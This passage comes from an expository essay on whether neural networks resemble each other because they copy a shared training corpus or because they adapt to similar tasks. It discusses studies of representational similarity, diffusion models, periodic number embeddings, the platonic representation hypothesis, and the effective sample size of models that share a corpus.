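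Separate developers can also draw on the same prepared data, which is a more specific common source than the web. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens for *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nemotron, a family of datasets released by the chip company NVIDIA. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) names Nemotron as the main source of the model's updated English web text and code, and says that other groups' open models generated some of its new synthetic data.

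### Drift and selection in the text itself

If models learn from text and then write more of it, the text itself can evolve. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies this process with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. In the simplest case, a model replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus in each generation with $M$ new words drawn at random according to their current frequencies. If a word has frequency $\mu_t$ and appears $K_t$ times in the new batch, its next frequency is

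$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\mu_t + \alpha \frac{K_t}{M}.$$

A word's frequency stays the same on average, but chance moves it up or down in each new batch. A word that makes up one millionth of the corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million words. If that batch replaces the whole corpus, the absent word is lost permanently. Population geneticists call this drift, and it is how rare gene variants disappear from small populations even when they aren't harmful.

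Riis also proves that a later model trained on the resulting text recovers that text's next-word probabilities, if the model is flexible enough to represent them. He calls this inheritance. In this theory, texts are the evolving population, and they reproduce through models.

The outcome depends on whether people or programs select what to publish. If they publish whatever models generate, Riis's corpus settles into a state that a model with a short memory can reproduce. If they select for correctness or quality, the corpus can keep patterns that such a model could not produce. Riis does not claim that transformers follow his equations exactly. In the bridge example, suppose that a tenth of the pages give the correct date and each generation of pages copies dates at random from the last. The correct date then has a one in ten chance of eventually replacing the wrong one. Editors who check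 dates against the bridge's records would improve those odds, and later models would inherit the corrections.

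## Tests that separate copying from adaptation

Two models trained on the same documents should be similar under both the ancestry reading and the environment reading, because they have received the same material and faced the same conditions. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by training two networks on different documents from the same distribution. If networks are alike because of the material they received, they should be less alike without shared documents. If they are alike because they adapted to similar conditions, they should be almost as similar with different documents, just as any stretch of open sea would favour flippers.

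A researcher can also test whether the shared trait was already in the data by counting words or averaging pictures in the corpus, without using a network. The date 1907, for example, is on the web pages before any model trains on them, but the pages contain no French detector. A trait that shows up in these measurements could have passed from the corpus to the models, while one that does not show up has to form during training.

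| Situation | Ancestry reading | Environment reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, same task | Similar | Similar |
| Different documents from one distribution, same task | Less similar | Almost as similar |
| Same images, different tasks | Similar | Different |
| Simple counts reveal the trait in the data | Models should share it | Models should share it if it lowers the loss |
| Simple counts do not reveal the trait | No reason to expect it | Models should share it if the task leaves few alternatives |

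Copying and adaptation predict the same traits in networks that share both documents and task. Their predictions also nearly match for traits that simple counts of the corpus reveal, because recording a regularity in the corpus usually also lowers a network's loss.

Networks trained on different documents can still share a source, since different pages may repeat one earlier text. Removing duplicates helps only in part, because two halves of Shakespeare's works, for example, would still share an author even though they have no scene in common.

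### Networks with no training items in common

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Vu and colleagues varied how much training data two networks shared. In the first version of the study, from 2025, they trained pairs of image classifiers, small language models and variational autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, task and amount of data, but the proportion of items they shared ranged from 0 to 1. For the language models, the researchers split a corpus into blocks and assigned blocks to the networks at random.

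The CKA score at zero overlap is the most important result. The table gives the endpoints of the straight lines that Li, Vu and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Training data | Test items | CKA, nothing shared | CKA, everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
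| TinyImageNet photographs | House numbers | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Shakespeare | Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sharing items makes networks more alike. For the two sets of photographs, overlap explained 98% of the variation in similarity scores on familiar images. But the effect is small. Classifiers with no training photographs in common scored about four fifths as high as classifiers with identical ones. Even with identical photographs the score was only 0.57, so chance differences between training runs reduced similarity more than replacing every photograph did. The autoencoders scored about 0.99 at every level of overlap, so more overlap could hardly raise their scores. Li, Vu and colleagues suspect that these networks were too small to learn rich representations.

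Four fifths is an upper estimate, because some of the similarity may have nothing to do with training. Let $s_0$ be the score with no shared items, $s_1$ the score with identical items, and $b$ the score that untrained copies of the networks would get on the same test. The share of the learned similarity that survives without common items is

$$\frac{s_0 - b}{s_1 - b}.$$

For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, this is 79% if $b$ is 0 but only 29% if $b$ is 0.40. The classifiers agreed more about house numbers, which neither had trained on, than about the kinds of photograph they had learned to classify, so $b$ may well be substantial. The problem could be worse for the language models. The untrained transformers Usama and Chang compared scored 0.864, above the 0.80 that the Shakespeare models reached with no text in common, although the models and test items differed.

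CKA scores also depend on the choice of test images. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that when these span many categories, CKA measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. Two classifiers that both place dogs far from cars get a high score even if they arrange the dogs quite differently, and the disagreement shows only when every test image is a dog. The similarity at zero overlap may therefore consist largely of both networks having learned the same categories. They would still have learned this similarity from different photographs, but it would be a loose one, like that between the wings of bats and birds.

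In another experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues trained language models on mixtures of up to three collections, which included children's stories, computer code and Shakespeare, and varied how many collections each pair of models shared. On text from collections that neither model had seen, the fitted score rose from 0.58 for pairs that shared none to 1.00 for pairs that shared all, though results varied a lot around the fitted line. Models that share a collection also share its documents, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the particular documents. But replacing all the documents within one collection changed the score by less than 0.1, while replacing the collections themselves changed it by about 0.4. The kind of text seems to matter much more than the particular documents, as the environment reading predicts.

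### The same images with different tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the images identical and changing the task. They built a dataset, ColorShapeDigit800K, whose images can be classified in more than one way, and compared pairs of classifiers whose tasks overlapped completely, by half or not at all. The fitted CKA was 0.65 with the same task, 0.33 with half the task shared and 0.01 with none. On photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.44 to 0.10.

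A score near zero makes sense if the two tasks depend on unrelated properties. Suppose every image shows a coloured shape, and colour and shape vary independently. A network that names colours can place all red images close together, whatever their shape, while a network that names shapes can do the same with all circles, whatever their colour. How close two images are in one network then doesn't help predict how close they are in the other.

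This is evidence against the idea that networks resemble each other because they trained on the same images. A defender of the ancestry reading could correctly reply that labels are part of a corpus too, so the two classifiers did not receive the same data. But that reply gives up much of the original claim, because the labels determine which answers the loss rewards, which makes them the part of the data that looks most like an environment.

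Nobody can run quite the same test on ordinary language models. Their label for a stretch of text is the next token, which comes from the text itself, so two models trained on the same documents with the same objective automatically have the same task. This is one reason the ancestry question is harder to settle for language models than for image classifiers.

Li, Vu and colleagues compared the kinds of overlap using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the amount of overlap helps predict the CKA score. Mutual information is zero if the two are unrelated.

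| What varied | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Shared data | 0.360 |
| Shared task, identical images | 0.566 |
| Both together | 0.747 |

The figure for the task is about one and a half times the figure for data, but this does not show that the task matters that much more. The task figure comes from one architecture and one artificial dataset, with three levels of overlap. The data figure averages over several kinds of network, including the autoencoders, whose scores hardly changed. Mutual information also measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large the effect is. If overlap raised CKA by exactly 0.01 every time, overlap and CKA would have high mutual information despite the tiny effect.

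The 2026 version of the study also covers large language models and diffusion models. It finds clear associations for image and text classifiers, and weaker ones for models that generate language. More similar vision models were also more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. So CKA, despite its faults, detects something that affects how these networks behave.

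### Generating the same face from different photographs

An earlier experiment gives a more striking case of agreement without shared items. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it little by little. To do this it needs a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image $x$ from a noisy one, $y = x + z$, where $z$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaged over all possible images, the estimate with the lowest squared error is

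$$f^{*}(y) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y],$$

the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by how probable each is. The distribution of images and the noise level fix this function completely. Two networks that come close to it must also come close to each other, even if they learned from different images, much as equal predictions force linearly related representations in identifiability theory.

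Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how the number of training images affects whether a diffusion model copies them. They removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained pairs of denoising networks on sets of faces that did not overlap. They then generated a face from each network, starting from the same random noise. With 100 or fewer training images, each network produced a near copy of one of its own training faces, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any face in either training set.

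The two explanations seem to apply at different corpus sizes. Networks trained on a small corpus copy its images literally, so networks with different corpora produce different results. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) gave a denoiser trained on only ten images a new face with a little noise added. The network turned the face into one of its training images, and returned to the same image when they repeated the procedure. In a large corpus, no single image has much influence on the result.

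CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of roughly 10,000 people, so two sets of 100,000 would normally show many of the same celebrities. A defender of the ancestry reading could count those people as a common source. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) found the same agreement using two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 portraits from FFHQ, a Flickr dataset that does not centre on particular celebrities. Faces generated by models trained on different sets resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training image. This held for two quite different architectures.

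Wang and colleagues traced much of the agreement to something simple. If a denoiser can only use linear operations, the best one depends on just two properties of the training images, their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how pixels vary together:

$$D(y) = \mu + (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,(y - \mu).$$

This denoiser pulls the noisy image towards the average face, most strongly in directions where faces vary little. In a direction where the training images have variance $\lambda$, it keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of the deviation from the average. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 1 and two sets of photographs have variances of 9.1 and 8.9 in some direction, the fractions are 0.901 and 0.899, so the two denoisers act almost identically in that direction. Large random samples from one distribution nearly always have similar means and variances,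 and the linear denoisers for the two training sets produced nearly identical outputs. These outputs also looked rather like those of the real networks.

The linear account is far from complete. Generated faces closer to the linear prediction agreed more across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

Wang and colleagues then divided the images so that the two sets differed in mean or variance. Networks trained on these mismatched sets agreed much less than the original pairs did. Neither the mismatched pairs nor the original ones had any training images in common, so shared images cannot explain the difference. The original pairs agreed because their images, though different, had similar statistics.

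Even the large networks differ in how they remove small amounts of noise. Pavlova and Wei repeated the experiment of Kadkhodaie and colleagues with 100,000 faces per network, confirmed the main result, and extended it to two other training objectives. They then gave both networks real faces with only a little noise. The two networks removed noise in very similar directions at a noise level of 1.0, but at 0.001 the cosine similarity of those directions fell to 0.55 (1 is a perfect match), although the cleaned images still looked alike.

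This disagreement counts less against the environment reading than it may seem to. A denoiser that leaves all the noise in place has a squared error of about $\sigma^2$ per pixel, which is 1 at the higher noise level and one millionth at the lower, so getting the tiny corrections right at the lower level barely reduces the training loss. Neither network had learned to denoise well at the low noise levels where they disagreed. Below 0.05, the denoised image was further from the clean one than the noisy image had been.

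The shared architecture also contributes to the agreement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers tend to represent images with wave-like patterns that follow the outlines of objects. These patterns work well for photographs, but the networks partly kept them even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better.

### Periodic patterns in number tokens

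Researchers can most easily check whether a trait was already in the data when they can measure it in both the data and the models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines one such trait, the way language models represent numbers. Many models treat each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. The model receives "37" as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that it ends in 7 or comes after 36, and learns a vector for it called an embedding. Any arithmetical order among the embeddings must come from how people use numbers in text.

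Fu and colleagues looked for patterns that repeat as one counts upwards. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, the power of the pattern with frequency $\nu$ is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{1000}\left( \Bigl\lVert \sum_{n} e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n) \Bigr\rVert^2 + \Bigl\lVert \sum_{n} e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n) \Bigr\rVert^2 \right),$$

where the sums run over all thousand numbers and $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ adds up a vector's squared entries. The formula compares the embeddings with a wave that completes $\nu$ cycles for each step from one number to the next. If the embeddings repeat every ten numbers, the terms reinforce one another at $\nu = 1/10$, and the power has a spike there.

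A made-up embedding could have a single entry, which is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers. At $\nu = 1/10$ the hundred multiples of ten all fall at the same point of the wave, so the cosine sum is 100, the sine sum is 0 and the power is $100^2/1000 = 10$. At $\nu = 0.13$ they fall at evenly spread points and their contributions cancel exactly. They line up again at $\nu = 1/5$ and $\nu = 1/2$, so this single entry produces spikes at periods of 10, 5 and 2.

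Fu and colleagues found spikes at those three periods in every model they examined that had trained on natural text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The same spikes appeared when they used no model and replaced each number with its frequency in the training text. People write 50 and 200 more often than 47 and 203, so the frequencies rise and fall with a period of ten.

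### Remainders that a classifier can read

A spike might suggest that a model has learned something about arithmetic, such as which numbers have the same last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embedding to predict the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T = 2$ the remainder is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd, and for $T = 10$ it is the last digit. They scored the classifier by Cohen's kappa, given here as a percentage, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy.

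They also proved that a spike is necessary for reading remainders in this way but does not guarantee it. Their proof uses embeddings with one entry,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and every number ending in 8 lies between 40 and 43, so a classifier can separate them easily. With $B = 50$, the numbers 7, 8, 17 and 18 lie at 35, 40, 85 and 90. The last digits are now mixed along the line, and no linear classifier can be right more than 10.9% of the time. The spikes at period ten and its fractions have the same total power in both cases, because that power depends only on $A$.

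Fu and colleagues tested which networks learn readable remainders by training models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared a transformer with two designs that carry a running summary of the text, the older LSTM and the recent Gated DeltaNet.

| Representation | Odd or even (kappa) | Last digit (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
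| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | About 0 | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number, no model | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM's embeddings had a larger spike at period ten than the transformer's, but a classifier could not read the last digit from them at all. Most of their variation was unrelated to the last digit and obscured the part that was related. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer and rejoin its output, largely fixed this. They raised the LSTM's kappa for classifying numbers as odd or even from chance to 85.

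The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also made a difference. The transformer scored 85.4 for the last digit with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Another design, Mamba-2, did slightly better with AdamW. The spikes were nearly identical with either optimizer.

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and the optimizer fixed and damaged the training data in various ways.

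| Change to the training data | Last digit (kappa) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes survived all of these changes, even the last, which preserves only how often each number occurs. The readable remainders faded gradually as the models lost information about which words and numbers go together. They seem to depend on many small clues, perhaps such as round numbers often following "about" and prices often ending in 9. They are also useful, since the undamaged model learned addition faster than the one with redrawn numbers when Fu and colleagues later taught it to both.

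### Learning remainders from addition

Models can also acquire readable remainders without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, split these numbers into groups of three digits. To add 789,654 and 456,789, the model has to produce the group 443, because 654 and 789 make 1,443 and the thousand carries over. In general, each group of the answer is

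$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the corresponding groups of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. Each group of the answer is thus itself a remainder. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, arranging numbers by their remainders on division by those helps with the task. With both optimizers, the models developed spikes at the expected periods and scored close to 100 for all three remainders.

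Shorter sums, in which both numbers and their total fitted into single tokens, had no such effect. The models could learn the answers to these sums in several ways. The spikes depended on the optimizer and the random start, and readable remainders did not appear. In another test, with six-digit sums, models learned the remainders when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it made most numbers single tokens. The sums were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from how the numbers were tokenized.

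Fu and colleagues also tried other number systems. Models that learned addition in base 15 developed readable remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, but none appeared in base 16. They attribute this to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of smaller numbers without common factors. They conclude that "convergent evolution thus inherits its periods from the numeral system". This fits the inherited-environment reading, since people devised base ten and passed it on, and it now shapes even models whose training data contains no sentences.

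### How far the numbers fit each explanation

The spikes are a good candidate for copying. They exist in the corpus before training, appear in models of every design, and can be learned from word frequencies alone. Fu and colleagues observe that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw frequencies, and suggest that its number embeddings captured little else. If so, two LSTMs with the same spikes would match because both had copied how often people write each number.

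However, as with the ant mimics, a trait can exist in the surroundings first and still be an adaptation. A language model that encodes how common each number is makes better predictions, so training would favour the spikes even without anything like copying. The test shows where the pattern came from, but not whether the model inherited it or adapted to it.

The remainders that a classifier can read from embeddings fit adaptation much better. Raw frequencies do not contain them, networks of different designs learn them to different degrees, and they improve performance on a later task. Models can also learn them from either text or addition problems. If one model learned the last digit from web pages and another from addition problems, a common corpus could not explain the similarity, though both would still depend on base ten. The similarity may be loose, since a classifier's success at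 reading the last digit from both sets of embeddings does not show that the embeddings have the same shape.

Fu and colleagues call both the spikes and the readable remainders convergent evolution, and compare them to the eyes that vertebrates and cephalopods such as squid evolved separately. They are among the few researchers who openly treat training data as part of the environment. But they use the term because different systems reached similar results under "shared constraints from training data and tokenization", so their definition already counts data as a constraint. They do not consider whether the spikes might be inherited.

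The line between what a corpus contains and what a network adds is also not sharp. Fu and colleagues included PPMI, which makes word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other, without training a neural network. Its vectors scored 27.1 for the last digit, compared with 0 for raw frequencies and 85.4 for the best transformer. Counting pairs of words instead of single words therefore recovers some of the trait from the corpus, and a more elaborate count might recover more.

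## How each reading changes the platonic representation hypothesis

Language models that pick up the last digits of numbers get the pattern from base ten, which people invented. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) trace the similarity of networks to something deeper than human convention, arguing that networks with different objectives and different kinds of training data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". If so, a network's resemblance to other networks is a sign that it represents the world well, though a much weaker one if the resemblance comes from training on the same text.

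### The hypothesis and its first evidence

The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, the prisoners are networks, the shadows are photographs and sentences, and the things outside are events in the world. A photograph of a beach and a written description of it both depend on the same beach. A network that models photographs well and one that models text well should therefore represent the similarities among beaches, deserts and forests in much the same way.

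The platonic representation hypothesis combines two claims. One is that successful networks become alike, which researchers call the Anna Karenina scenario after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The other is that the networks are converging on a model of the world. The first could be true and the second false if every successful network distorted the world in the same way.

To test the first claim, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours for each photograph. They also tried the models on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more of the tasks had more similar representations.

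The sample was uneven, though. Forty-nine of the models had the same small architecture and learning objective, but each had learned from a different set of images, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were transformers that had learned mostly from large collections of real photographs. The strongest models had probably seen real photographs, and the test pictures were photographs too. If so, the strong models also had more similar training data than the weak ones, which could explain part of the trend.

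Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then checked whether pictures that a vision model placed close together had captions that a language model also placed close together. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher on this test, and the relationship was roughly linear.

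The alignment score rose only to about 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the best-aligned pairs of models shared about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, although Huh and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers, which raises the chance level somewhat. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still to explain. When they used CKA instead, they found only a very weak trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has since disputed the original measurements.

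CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures paired with captions, aligned better with language models than the other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training on image labels alone. So a vision model's alignment with language models depends partly on whether its training data contained language, as we would expect under any of the four readings of the data's role.

### Three pressures towards convergence

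Huh and colleagues give three reasons for networks to converge and call them "selective pressures". That term belongs to the environment reading, although their paper is not about homology.

The first pressure is the contravariance principle applied to the number of tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. The second is network size. If there is one best representation, two large networks can both reach it, while a small network may be unable to express it and learn a similar one instead. The third is that training tends to favour simple solutions. Large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but there are fewer simple ones.

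All three pressures push a network to fit its data well. Huh and colleagues argue that with enough data it will also fit reality well, but that follows only if the data is a fair sample of reality. In the bridge example, a larger model trained on more web pages would become more confident that the bridge opened in 1907. Huh and colleagues accept something close to this, since they expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, so that the models' biases "more accurately reflect the data's biases". They also expect larger models to make fewer false statements, but only if future training data is a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements of the world.

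"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also names a rival explanation, sociological bias. Researchers often want AI systems to reason and perform like people, and this goal may have steered models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available computer chips also tend to win out. The Umwelt representation hypothesis later extended this caveat from designers and hardware to datasets.

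### How two learners could recover the same statistics

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world, which consists of a sequence of separate events $z_1, \dots, z_T$ drawn from an unknown distribution $P(Z)$. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a word. Huh and colleagues assume that each event gives exactly one picture and one word, and that no two events give the same picture or the same word.

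A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs happened close together in time, and the rest are random. The learner has to tell which are which, and its score for a pair is the dot product of the two vectors it has learned, $f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)$. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. Genuine pairs turn up with probability $P(x_a, x_b)$ and random ones with probability $P(x_a)P(x_b)$, so, apart from a constant, the best score is

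$$K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) = \ln \frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that 10% of events are waves and 10% are sand. If the two were unrelated, 1% of neighbouring pairs would be a wave followed by sand. If the real figure is 4%, four times as high, their PMI is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

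The one-to-one assumption does its work at the next step. Since every wave gives one picture and one word, pictures of waves are exactly as common as the word for them, and the same is true of every pair. The PMI of two pictures therefore equals the PMI of the two words, and both equal the PMI of the underlying events:

$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b) - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b) - c_Y.$$

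The vision learner $f_X$ and the language learner $f_Y$ end up with the same geometry, though neither has seen any of the other's data.

Without the assumption, the equality fails. Suppose gulls occur near the sea eight times as often as chance would predict, and eagles half as often. The PMI with the sea is 2.08 for gulls and −0.69 for eagles. If writers call both "bird", and the two are equally common, the word's PMI with the sea is $\ln 4.25$, or 1.45. The vision learner places gulls near the sea and eagles away from it, while the language learner places both at the same point in between.

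Huh and colleagues say that their proof covers only one-to-one observations. Images and text don't always meet that condition, since a caption can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a picture. They suggest that two models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. As a first test, they gave language models shorter and longer descriptions of the same images, and the longer ones produced better alignment with vision models.

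A second assumption is easier to miss. In the idealized world both learners observe every event, whereas people choose what to photograph and what to write about. If $R$ stands for being recorded, a learner can recover only

$$\ln \frac{P(z_a,z_b \mid R)}{P(z_a \mid R)\,P(z_b \mid R)}.$$

If photographers and writers both prefer cows in meadows to cows in sheds, a model trained on photographs and one trained on text will learn the same exaggerated association between cows and grass. The proof would still hold, but it would be about recorded events rather than events in the world. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that interpretation, the mathematics applies equally to fantasy novels and photographs of real places, so the link to reality has to come from outside the mathematics.

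*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align but calls the platonic explanation unmotivated. It objects that $P(Z)$ is a probability distribution and not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. One can answer that the learners converge on the table of PMI values, which represents some of the statistics of $P(Z)$. This table is less than a model of reality, since it includes only which events tend to occur together.

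### Related species and copied customs

Counting each of the 78 vision models as a separate piece of evidence for convergence may repeat a mistake biologists once made with species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) explained that species are not independent data points, because they share ancestors.

Suppose a biologist measures eight species to see whether brain size increases in proportion to body size. If all eight split from one ancestor at the same moment and then evolved separately, they are eight independent cases. If they are instead four pairs of close relatives, the members of each pair are nearly the same, and the biologist has little more than four independent cases. In Felsenstein's worst example, forty species form two groups of twenty. A standard test finds a significant relationship between two traits, although neither group shows one on its own.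 The test finds it because the two groups have different averages, and a line can always be drawn through two points. Felsenstein estimates that the number of independent points in the diagram is closer to 3 than 40.

His remedy is to analyse differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so whatever they both inherited cancels out. A family tree of $n$ species gives $n-1$ such differences, each independent of the others under his model of evolution.

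The same trick would help with the language models. The LLaMA models of different sizes learned from much the same text, so if the larger ones align better with vision models, different corpora are unlikely to be the reason. But the larger ones may simply have absorbed more of the corpus. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* makes this point about stronger models that share training data, which could be growing alike because they are better at learning the dataset's quirks.

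Anthropologists met the problem a century before Felsenstein, and now call it Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs across many peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. Francis Galton commented from the audience, and the Institute's journal printed his remarks the next year as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) paraphrases his point as being that customs with a common source are duplicate copies of one original. Ten societies that took a custom from one neighbour do not provide ten independent tests of what causes it.

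Common descent is only one reason societies resemble each other; neighbouring societies also share climate, crops and diseases. Bromham and colleagues used data on 50 countries to re-examine claims that a heavy load of parasites makes societies more authoritarian or less democratic. Once they allowed for both relatedness and geographic distance, the associations were weak or absent.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated 236 nations with two traits that had no effect on each other. A sound test would give a false positive 5% of the time. An ordinary regression gave one up to 36% of the time when cultural ancestry strongly influenced both traits, and up to 77% of the time when location did. This shows that cases can be far from independent without any common descent, although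 location reflects more than shared environment, because neighbours also borrow ideas from each other.

### How many models a set of models is worth

Statisticians have a formula for the damage. Suppose that $n$ models each estimate some quantity, that their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

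An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that the dependent ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 78 models and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives $78/39.5$, or about 2. The 0.5 is illustrative and was not measured on these models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models acting as judges and points out that the result can never exceed $1/r$, no matter how many judges the panel has.

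| Correlation between errors | 10 models are worth | 78 models are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 78 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a small correlation matters in a large sample. At a correlation of 0.1, going from ten models to 78 adds the equivalent of fewer than four independent cases. Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources, such as forecasts or expert opinions, are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

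The correlation in the formula has to be between the models' errors, though, not their votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked five language models to evaluate software packages and compared the spread of their votes with the spread expected from independent voting at the same overall rate. The actual spread was about three times as large, which gave a correlation of 0.52 and an effective size of about 1.6. But this calculation counts agreement on correct answers as dependence, so five models that were always right would have an effective size of one.

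The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that models will agree about the truth, so an alignment score cannot stand in for $r$ either. Separating truth from shared error requires an answer key, and nobody has one for representations. Using multiple-choice tests, which do have answer keys, Kim and colleagues conclude that language models also converge in their errors as they improve. Tempting wrong answers may explain some of this convergence, but it is still a problem for anyone who treats growing agreement among strong models as a sign of growing accuracy.

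Effective sample size also depends on what one wants to estimate. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) stresses this point and notes that in extreme cases $n$ related species can provide only as much information as one. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) shows that for some quantities, the estimate stays uncertain no matter how many species from one family tree are added. For models, the question may be about the corpus or the world, and the same 78 models can provide plenty of evidence about one but little about the other.

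### One corpus or many

In one diagram, an arrow runs from the world to a single corpus, and 78 arrows run from that corpus to 78 models. In another, 78 arrows run from the world to 78 separate corpora, and each corpus has one arrow to one model.

Let $w$ be some fact about the world, such as the year the bridge opened. In the single-corpus diagram, the corpus contains $w+u$, where $u$ is the error in the corpus, and model $i$ answers $w+u+e_i$, where $e_i$ is the model's own error. Give each kind of error a variance of 1. Averaging the 78 answers shrinks the models' own errors to almost nothing but leaves $u$ untouched:

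| Diagram | Variance of the average as an estimate of the corpus | Variance as an estimate of the world |
|---|---|---|
| One corpus, 78 models | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| Six corpora, 13 models each | Not one corpus | 0.18 |
| 78 corpora, one model each | Not one corpus | 0.026 |

Any two models trained on the same corpus have errors about the world that correlate at 0.5, because they share $u$, which is half of the variance. At that correlation, 78 models give about as much information about the world as two independent models. Dividing the 78 among six independent corpora would raise that to about eleven. A researcher who has one corpus and wants to know about the world should therefore look for a second corpus before training more models.

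Information theory gives a more general version. If the models learn about the world only through the corpus $C$, then

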